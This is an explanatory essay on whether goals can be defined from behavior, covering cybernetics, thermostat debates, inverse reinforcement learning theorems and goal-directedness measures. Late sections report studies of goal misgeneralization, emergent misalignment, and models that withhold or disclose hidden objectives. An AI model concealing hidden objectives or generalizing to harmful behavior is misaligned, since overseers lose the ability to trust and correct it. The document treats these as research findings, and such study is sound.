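# Limits of behavioral definitions of goals when applied to machine learning systems

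## The cybernetic definition of purpose and the thermostat objection

Goal-directedness is the property of acting towards some outcome. Philosophers have long disputed what this property consists in, and the question became practical once engineers began to train machines whose inner workings nobody had designed by hand. Behavioral accounts hold that whether a system has a goal depends only on its inputs, outputs and effects on the world, while mechanistic accounts hold that it depends on the process inside the system that produces the behavior.

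Suppose an engineer trains a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, to steer a simulated mouse through mazes. The network receives a picture of the maze and returns a move. The mouse earns a point when it reaches the cheese, and a training program adjusts the numbers to make moves that led to points more probable. In every training maze, the cheese is in the top right corner. By the end of training, the mouse gets there almost every time. Is the network's goal to reach the cheese or the corner, or does it have no goal?

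The network's policy is the rule that maps each situation to a move, or to probabilities of moves. The scoring rule is a reward function, which scores states or actions by how desirable they are. The engineer wrote the reward function and can read it, but it belongs to the training set-up, and the finished network need not contain anything like it. The engineer ends up with a policy, and the question is what would make it true that this policy aims at something.

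During the Second World War, a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer made the best-known attempt to answer that kind of question from outward behavior. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts that two of them had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work drew their attention to negative feedback, a form of control in which the gap between the present state and a target state drives action that reduces the gap. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, uses a flush toilet as an example. When the water in the tank drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve. Water then flows in and raises the float until the valve closes.

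### The definition of 1943

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose through a series of divisions. It defines behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings that an observer can detect from outside. This definition deliberately excludes the object's structure and inner organization, which the paper assigns to a separate kind of study that it calls functional.

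"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then divides behavior by its source of energy. In active behavior the object itself supplies the energy of the output, while a thrown stone or a soaring bird is passive. Active behavior is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The paper divides purposeful behavior by whether it uses feedback. A snake strikes too fast for signals from the prey to correct the movement, so its strike has a purpose but no feedback. When signals from the goal do correct the movement, the paper calls the behavior teleological. It divides teleological behavior further by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going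 to be.

Under the cybernetic definition, some machines are purposeful and others are not. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself. A roulette wheel is not, since its makers designed it to behave without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. Neither does a gun, since one can fire it at random.

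The weak point of the definition is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that the definition is relatively vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because they consider purpose in voluntary action a physiological fact. In their example, someone who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth, and the muscles follow. That may be right, but it is an odd argument for them to use because it relies on what happens inside a person, which their method had set aside a page earlier.

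"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" tries to make purpose precise through feedback. It defines teleological behavior as behavior "controlled by the error of the reaction", meaning the difference between the object's present state and the final state that the observer interprets as its purpose. This definition is in tension with the rest of the paper's method because it makes a claim about what causes the output, which an observer can't settle by watching a film of the moving object. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer sets a machine to strike a lamp even though the machine is insensitive to light. As long as the lamp stays put, this machine and a light-seeking one may follow the same path, though only the light-seeking one has feedback. An observer would have to move the lamp to tell them apart.

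Moving the lamp tests the object from outside, so the account is still behavioral, but it now depends on what the object would do if disturbed as well as on what it did. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that the 1943 paper defines feedback purely by observable inputs and outputs and leaves causes to the functional study of a system's internal workings. This reading fits the paper's closing remark that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality", but it fits poorly with the word "controlled", which suggests causation.

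The feedback requirement excludes some things, such as a rock rolling down a hill. The rock ends at the bottom, but if it is shoved sideways halfway down, it comes to rest somewhere else, because nothing in its motion corrects for the shove. A thermostat meets the requirement because it keeps the furnace running longer when someone opens a window in the heated room.

### Taylor's attack and an expensive concession

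The philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that if behavior is any change relative to surroundings, a static object behaves whenever the things around it move. This is a fair objection to the definition of behavior, but it has little effect on the later definitions, because a static object supplies no energy and so never counts as active. His remark about "correlation" is more serious, because the 1943 paper uses that word to define a goal but never defines the word itself. If it means only that two things stand in some mutual relation, then nearly every process ends in a correlation with something, as when a rock comes to rest against a tree.

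He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. In his view, purpose requires a desire for something in the future and a belief, perhaps unconscious, that the behavior will bring it about.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Their best example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what difference it makes to the analysis of the car's behavior whether a human being drives it or mechanical sensors and controls guide it. It makes no difference to the man on the road. This is a strong reply to someone who thinks every purpose requires desires and beliefs. It doesn't solve the problem with "correlation", because a car that keeps closing in on the man also keeps closing in on his coat.

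Another of their points matters more for trained networks. A designer may build a weapon whose organization directs it at innocent people, even though the designer did not intend this. On this view, a machine's goal is whatever its behavior corrects towards, regardless of what its maker wanted. The engineer with the maze network therefore cannot answer the question by saying that she meant the mouse to find cheese.

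According to Nahas, the reply also conceded that passive behavior can be purposeful, and gave a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. A compass needle returns to north when someone knocks it aside, but a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl. The requirement that the object supply its own energy had been the simplest way to exclude cases like the marble.

### Marbles, pendulums and value

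Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* uses a marble in a bowl as its central example against the whole family of theories that grew out of cybernetics. Later theories in this family, above all the philosopher Ernest Nagel's, replaced "correlation" with two better-defined marks. Behavior is plastic if it can reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. The marble's behavior has both marks, as does that of a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind, but nobody thinks either object has a goal.

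The natural response is that these systems are too simple to have goals, and Bedau examines attempts to say what they lack. If a system must have at least two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the local temperature changes its length. If it must have two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the forces to work in coordination excludes a genuine case of goal-directedness, because the kidneys and muscles that keep the water in a mammal's blood near 90% each respond to the blood and not to each other. Nagel later suggested that the system's own structure must bring about the balance between disturbance and correction, but a bowl's structure does that too, since smashing the bowl destroys the balance. Requiring complicated causes doesn't help either, because a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles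 on the Golden Gate Bridge, which Bedau imagines, is still a pendulum.

A defender of the 1943 definition can point to a difference between the thermostat and the marble in a bowl that is not covered by these amendments. In a thermostat, one part registers the temperature, and its state switches a separate supply of energy. In the bowl, gravity acting on the slope returns the marble, and no part registers anything. This seems to be the difference, but it is one of internal organization, so anyone who relies on it has begun to give a mechanistic account.

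Bedau proposes that value distinguishes goal-directed systems from equilibrium systems such as a marble settling in a bowl. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a steam engine's speed regulator is good for the people who use the engine. If the marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, they would become part of a goal-directed system, although their physics would be unchanged. He rejects the idea that a system is goal-directed only if some human takes an interest in its end state, because undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and caring where a marble ends up does not give the marble a goal. The proposal works well for the marble but is less useful for the maze network, because reaching the cheese and reaching the corner benefited the engineer equally throughout training.

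### Goals that are never reached

A behavioral definition of purpose also has trouble with things that have a goal but never reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-following machine that overshoots its target, overcorrects, and misses by more with each swing. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The patient plainly means to drink, but it is less clear what in the machine's motion makes the light its goal.

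The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised the general problem in 1959 and again in 1963, using the example of a cat that crouches before a mousehole. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, describes his argument and what became of it. If there is no mouse in the hole, no signals come from the goal and no final correlation with it ever arises, yet the cat is still waiting for a mouse. If the definition no longer requires that the goal object exist or that the cat ever reach it, the crouch fits many goals equally well, including a bird.

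An obvious repair is to appeal to hypothetical behavior: if a mouse had come out, the cat would have caught it. Tugby shows how hard it is to state this condition correctly. Suppose the owner would have offered the cat salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then have left the mouse alone, although it had been waiting for one. One can add that the cat's inner state must stay the same throughout, but an account that mentions the cat's psychology is no longer purely behavioral. Even with that condition, outside interference can mislead. If a bird of prey means to kill but always strikes slightly off and only wounds, its actual and hypothetical behavior both suggest that it aims to wound. Adding "provided that no obstacle intervenes" makes the formula empty if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, because the formula then means only that the outcome will occur unless something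 stops it.

Tugby takes the failures of these analyses as a reason to consider that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems, which explains what they would do and does not reduce to it. He does not claim to have proved that no such analysis can work. He mentions the alternative that a goal is an inner representation of the end state, but doubts that simple systems literally have such representations. This doubt has less force against a network with millions of parameters.

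Some of these puzzles matter less for machine learning than for cats, because a researcher can copy a network, restart it from an identical state and run it in ten thousand mazes with nothing to distract it. But these repeated trials don't resolve Scheffler's other example, the bowl of cream. The cat would also have gone after cream if it had appeared, so a list of the things the cat would have pursued doesn't identify what it was crouching for.

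### Two complaints about the thermostat

The thermostat became the standard objection to behavioral definitions, and people use it to make two quite different complaints.

One objection to the 1943 definition of purpose is that too many things meet it. In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms and breaks the furnace circuit at the set temperature. The thermostat fully meets the definition, and if having a goal requires nothing more, the notion seems too easily satisfied to be worth arguing about. Not everyone objects to such a broad notion of goals. Tugby, in *Teleology*, says that thermostats are arguably goal-directed and allows that the water cycle might be too.

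The other objection is that the thermostat, even if it qualifies as purposeful, has no definite goal. Its goal could be to keep the room at 20 degrees, the air around the strip at 20 degrees, or the strip at a certain curvature. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, the room goes cold, which suggests that the goal is not to control the room's temperature. But heating the strip can't distinguish a goal about its temperature from one about its curvature, because one determines the other.

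A stricter definition of purpose could exclude thermostats, marbles and compass needles, but it would not necessarily identify which goal a system has. The cat would easily meet the stricter definition, and its observer would still wonder whether its goal was mice or cream. This second problem is worse for trained networks, because an engineer who accepts that the maze network has some goal still needs to know which one.

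The best-known dispute over thermostats was mostly about how broadly to apply mental terms. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a thermostat can have beliefs. He allowed it only three, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and gave it the goal that the room should be OK. He held that ascribing mental qualities to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He granted that nobody needs to do this for a thermostat, because its workings are plain. He thought it was useful for machines whose structure people only partly know. Neural networks fit that description.

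John Searle replied to McCarthy in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. This reply is less decisive than it sounds. McCarthy had proposed a way to use the word "belief" and explained why it was useful, and Searle's insistence that the word does not apply to thermostats does not show that McCarthy's usage lacks those benefits. It also doesn't help decide whether a system has beliefs when people have no settled opinion about it.

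Daniel Dennett sided with McCarthy in "True Believers" (1981), and his reply is the one that addresses definiteness. He agrees that crediting a thermostat with beliefs about heat goes too far, because the same control mechanism, connected to other sensors and switches, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing in the mechanism makes its states about temperature, so we can say only that it keeps some quantity within bounds. Dennett then imagines enriching the device's connections to the world with an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. Each addition leaves fewer other places where the device could be installed and still work, and so fewer interpretations that fit it. Dennett says that eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though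 others always remain possible in principle.

During training, the maze network presents the same problem as the bare thermostat. The cheese is always in the corner, so "get to the cheese" and "get to the corner" describe the network's behavior equally well. If the engineer moves the cheese and the mouse still runs to the empty corner, she can rule out the cheese as its goal. She cannot yet tell whether the goal is the corner or, say, the end of whatever path leads furthest up and to the right. Testing more mazes would separate those two goals, but other pairs would remain indistinguishable. Researchers studying reward functions later proved theorems about this ambiguity.

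## Why the same behavior fits many goals

Reinforcement learning, which produced the maze network, uses a reward function to train a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this process, starting from a policy and an environment and looking for the reward function that the policy serves. If it worked reliably, an engineer could learn the mouse's goal by watching it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed agent is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn it more reward. They then worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found many. One is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies earn the same and so all are optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This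 excludes the zero reward, but it is a rule of thumb that the observer adds without support from the behavior itself.

### Choosing the mazes

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that adding a constant to all of an optimal agent's rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change its behavior. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore create the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the two sets differ only in zero point and scale.

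The more serious ambiguity arises because a single environment offers the agent too few choices, as with Scheffler's cat, which had no chance to show whether it preferred mice or cream. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is worth a little too and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. An observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y instead of x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, then y is worth something, and the distances show roughly how much.

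Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can build any environment can recover the whole reward function, up to the choice of units. The observer first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. At each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying put and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The odds at which it switches give that state's reward. The observer can test many states at once, so even a large environment needs few experiments. But in simulations where the observer could only move walls on a 10-by-10 grid, and the best square was worth 10, the best reconstruction from any single maze was still wrong by more than 5 on some square.

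This result is encouraging for machine learning, because an engineer can build as many mazes as she likes. But it holds only if the agent has a reward function and that function isn't constant, since no series of experiments rules out the zero reward. The engineer can therefore use the method to identify the mouse's goal if it has one, but not to determine whether it has one.

The agent must also be optimal in every maze. Suppose the engineer moves the cheese and the mouse runs past it. If the mouse is optimal, it must care more about something else, but a real network may have failed to recognize cheese in the middle of a corridor.

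### Any goal, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and may or may not be rational. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

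Their subject is human preferences, but the construction works for any policy. Take a thermostat with two states, cold and warm, and two actions, heat and off. It heats when cold and switches off when warm. The natural description is that it aims at a comfortable room and does what brings this about. Three other descriptions fit its behavior just as well:

- Every action earns 0, and the planner is indifferent: it outputs "heat when cold, off when warm" for any reward function. This thermostat has no preferences and behaves as it does anyway.
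- Heating when cold earns 1, switching off when warm earns 1, and the opposite actions earn 0. The planner is greedy, so it picks the action with the highest immediate reward. In the cold it compares 1 for heating with 0 for staying off, and heats. This thermostat cares about its own switching and not at all about the room.
- Heating when cold earns −1, switching off when warm earns −1, and the opposite actions earn 0. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. In the cold it compares −1 with 0, and heats. This thermostat dislikes everything it does and never manages to avoid it.

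Watching the thermostat in more rooms wouldn't identify its goal. Its behavior across a thousand rooms is still a single policy, with the room as part of the state, so the same constructions apply. This is why Amin and Singh's method fails when the agent's rationality is unknown. In their experiments, they treat the choice of one state over another as evidence that the chosen state has the higher reward. If the planner might seek the lowest reward, the same choice could equally be evidence that the chosen state has the lower reward.

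Preferring the simplest description that fits the behavior does not reliably rule out the three strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three strange pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are nearly as simple as any pair that fits can be.

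A sensible description of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally and call it a conjecture. They do prove that, for suitable programming languages, a sensible description is about as simple as its negative, since the two differ only by two minus signs. In the negative, the person wants the reverse of everything and systematically fails to get it.

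The conjecture seems less secure for machines than for people. If a chess program actually searches for moves that lead to a win, "search for winning moves" may be by far the shortest description of its policy. Adding a few lines to that description could still produce a strange pair, so simplicity would not decisively favor the sensible one. But the shortest program would contain a recognizable goal. Noticing this requires looking at how the program computes the policy, which goes beyond a purely behavioral account.

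Armstrong and Mindermann caution that program length depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as "0" and every other pair takes pages. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. They reply that a reasonable language should make operations such as adding a minus sign short, but grant that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Designing a language to favor the right answer would also require already knowing that answer.

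Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People ascribe preferences and mistakes to one another all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation.

### What the usual assumptions leave open

In practice, researchers assume a particular kind of planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much ambiguity remains under the three most common assumptions. One is that the agent is optimal. Another is that it is Boltzmann-rational, which means that it takes better actions with higher probability, according to a fixed formula, but sometimes takes worse ones. The last is that it maximizes causal entropy: it pursues reward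 while keeping its choices as random as it can. (A measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness builds on a similar idea.)

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward function than one that doesn't, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses. Under both noisy assumptions, only two kinds of change to the reward function leave the policy the same. Potential shaping adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, adjusting for the discount on later rewards. The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average constant. Neither matters as long as the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit the behavior rank every possible policy in the same order. If the agent is optimal, the reward functions that fit its behavior share the same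 best policies but, in all but the tiniest environments, can rank the others differently.

This ambiguity becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. Suppose that an action leads to the left room or the right room with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either room produces the same behavior as 101 in the left room and −99 in the right, because both average 1. If the door to the left room then jams and the action always leads to the right, the action is worth 1 under the first reward function and −99 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the probabilities of outcomes, however small, some reward functions that fitted the old behavior are as far apart as the measure of distance used in the proof allows. The proof requires reward functions that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues had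 noted this condition for a similar theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023).

These results also assume that the observer is right about how the agent plans. Skalse and Abate found that the assumption of optimality tolerates essentially no error. The Boltzmann assumption tolerates more. An observer who misjudges how noisy the agent is can still recover the correct ranking of policies, and one who wants only the best policies needs little more than for the agent to take the best actions most often. A network that is good but not perfect at mazes may well meet that condition in the mazes it was trained on, but it is much less clear whether it does in a new maze.

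### The same goal with different beliefs

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal exactly may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its choices also depend on how it models the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to make as many patients healthy as it can. Blood pressure, which is also either 0 or 1, affects the disease. The patients fall into five equally common groups, which nobody can tell apart by observing them.

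The AI has correctly learned how often each treatment succeeds and how often success occurs with each blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds blood pressure at 1. The table shows which treatments will work for these patients according to two internal models, both of which match all observations so far.

| Patient group | Blood pressure without the drug | What works under model A | What works under model B |
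|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | neither | treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| Success rate of treatment 1 | | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Success rate of treatment 0 | | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The models make the same predictions for groups 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was always 1. Nobody has observed the other groups with a blood pressure of 1, so the models' predictions can differ there. An AI with model A will prescribe treatment 1 and an AI with model B will prescribe treatment 0, even though the two AIs have the same goal and the same past behavior.

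Bellot and colleagues prove that, after a change like this one, an observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative would do better even if the alternative failed in every case the data leave open and the decision succeeded in all of them. Treatment 1 is certain to help 40% of the patients, but treatment 0 might help as many as 80%, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. Treatment 0 is certain to help only 20%, and treatment 1 might help everyone, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either. If a blood pressure of 1 had been more common in training, the data would leave fewer cases open, and it would be easier to rule out a treatment.

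The theorem assumes a competent agent that understands the effects of its actions in training and always takes the action it expects to be best. The observer knows the agent's reward but is uncertain about its world model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out, however, that training may give an agent a goal that matches the intended one only in the training environment, a possibility Bellot and colleagues also discuss. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the outcome the observer measures, the observer can't rule out any decision. If the two usually agree, the observer can still draw weaker conclusions.

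### The coin at the end of the level

None of these theorems shows that a real network will end up with a goal its engineer didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the trained agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

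In the same paper, the mouse still ran to the top right corner when the cheese was no longer there.

"Run to the end" is ambiguous, since the agent might be moving right or heading for the wall. The experimenters tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. Amin and Singh recommend this kind of experiment, and the result is good evidence for "move right" over "move to the wall".

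Even so, "move right" doesn't fully describe the agent's behavior, because it missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have. The system also had a second trained component, a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. The system's moves therefore fit a different goal from its evaluations. Langosco and colleagues could find this mismatch because the critic outputs its estimate as a readable number, whereas extracting information from deeper in a network takes other tools, such as probes.

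It is hard to guess a network's goal from its training task. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency in maze agents trained to reach objects such as a red cross. In the same paper, agents trained on one object and then on another were still partly drawn to features of the first, even when the second object didn't share them. Two agents can therefore do equally well on the same final task and still prefer different things elsewhere because of what they learned earlier.

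The preferences were far from random, though. Brown and Young scored each object based on some of an agent's choices. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often. This result favors behavioral tests, since an observer who runs enough of them can predict many of an agent's choices, at least within one family of mazes.

More varied training also helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. But it is hard to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that when situations that separate two goals are rare in training, an agent with the wrong goal loses almost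 no reward on average. It recommends training methods that seek out the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods reduce the engineer's need to think of every rival goal in advance, but they can only find situations that the simulator can produce.

Language models show a similar ambiguity, although they often learn something closer to a general disposition than to a goal. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how training a model on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice on one topic, can make it misbehave on many unrelated subjects. The examples fit "give bad advice on this topic" and "be harmful" equally well.

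Training the same behavior can have different effects depending on the context. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), training models to admit factual errors made them more willing to disclose hidden objectives in other tasks. But when the training examples included an instruction to admit errors, the trained models disclosed nothing about their hidden objectives in several tasks. One plausible explanation is that the admissions in these examples fit both "be honest" and "follow the instruction", and the models learned something closer to the second.

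## Goals as useful predictions, and their dependence on the observer

Many goals fit the same behavior, but some are far more useful to an observer than others. Assuming that a chess program wants to win helps someone guess its next move, while assuming that it wants to make exactly the moves it makes is no help without a list of those moves. Dennett built his view of the mind on this difference. His intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and he holds that people are justified in adopting it wherever it predicts well. This suggests revising the behavioral account to say that a system has a goal to the extent that ascribing the goal predicts its behavior better than rival descriptions do.

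### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this comparison into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis describes a system by a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts the outputs that would achieve it. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of hypothesis, then uses Bayes' rule to update the odds according to how probable each kind made the observed behavior.

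A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the device description, "heat when it's too cold", and the goal description, "keep the temperature near the setting", are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device would take an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

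Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with four colored balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle headed for a balloon but made some mistakes. Under the device hypotheses, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was in the square ahead. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was much more probable. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was over 900 times as probable. The agent description was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, so a system can count as an agent without being very good at reaching its goal.

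Other trials show how much the result depends on the observer's hypotheses. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. The list of possible goals contained only the balloons, so the calculation left out avoiding walls, which someone might see as the triangle's goal. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It was classified as a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, and as an agent if the observer allowed for an occasional change. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

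A longer list of hypotheses wouldn't remove the problem. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every deterministic policy (one that involves no chance) is the only optimal policy for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment. The observer can suppose the system believes that any other action would make success permanently impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann needed strange planners to make every goal fit, but this agent is perfectly rational and only its beliefs are strange. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would often be useful, but their framework provides no way to rank it below a sensible one. In the calculation with agents and devices, the observer's prior probabilities for the hypotheses determine the ranking.

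### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the device hypotheses with a simpler baseline, random guessing. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better ascribing a goal to a system predicts its behavior than this baseline does.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, and cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Under the proposed goal, the mouse scores 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

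The observer needs to work out what a mouse with this goal would do. The mouse might pursue the goal imperfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. For each average reward that a mouse could earn, they take the most random policy that earns it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. In this example, each of these policies goes towards the cheese with some probability p. The observer chooses the p that best predicts what the real mouse does.

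The quality of the prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability that the observer assigned to what the mouse actually did. A perfect prediction gets 0, and worse predictions get lower numbers. The best choice is p = 0.8:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

An observer who overestimates the mouse with p = 0.9 scores −0.54. One who treats each move as a coin toss scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the improvement over the coin toss, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its goal-directedness is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, while a mouse that moves at random has a goal-directedness of 0.

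MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score for each decision can't exceed the logarithm of the number of available actions, and that a policy reaches this limit if it is the only optimal one for the goal. Although they don't apply this result to thermostats, it covers a thermostat that chooses between heating and switching off. If the goal is a comfortable room, only one of these actions is right in each state, so a working thermostat scores ln 2, or about 0.69, per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. Scores add up, so it scores about 69 over a hundred decisions.

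The thermostat objection also applies to this score, though in a milder form. The score measures how strongly behavior favors a goal over chance, and a thermostat's behavior favors a comfortable room over chance. In the comparison with devices, the thermostat was a borderline case because the rival explanations included a simple mechanical rule.

### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks from the top left corner to the top right. The squares between those corners are a cliff, and wind sometimes blows the agent towards it. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for each cliff square, and −1 for every other square.

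One experiment made the task progressively easier by letting more squares count as the goal. For each version, an optimal agent's score was calculated for the true reward function, and a program then searched for the reward function with the highest score.

| Length of the goal region in squares | Score for the true reward | Highest score found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
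| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the task became easier, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal, but the highest score hardly changed. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal that covered only those squares predicted its path better. An observer who took the highest-scoring goal to be the agent's goal would have been wrong. The search can also miss the best goal, as it did in the first row, where the true reward scored higher than any goal the search found.

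In the other experiment, the agents sometimes moved at random. The score for the true reward was 37.8 for the optimal agent, 2.4 with 10% random moves and 0.2 with 50%. The score probably fell so steeply at 10% because the measure is based on the assumption that agents avoid disastrous mistakes more carefully than harmless ones, whereas these agents were equally likely to make either. The result thus depends on how the observer thinks agents make mistakes, as it did in inverse reinforcement learning.

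### Problems with the score

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese goal, the same as one that always runs towards it, because the observer can predict both perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues argue that this suits the measure's purpose, since a mouse that misses the cheese every time isn't missing it by accident. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

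A more serious problem arises if the goal can concern the system's own actions. Every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score, because its goal can be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. They solve this by defining goals over something other than actions, such as the mouse's position. They also mention penalizing complicated goals, but this would require choosing a language in which to measure complexity.

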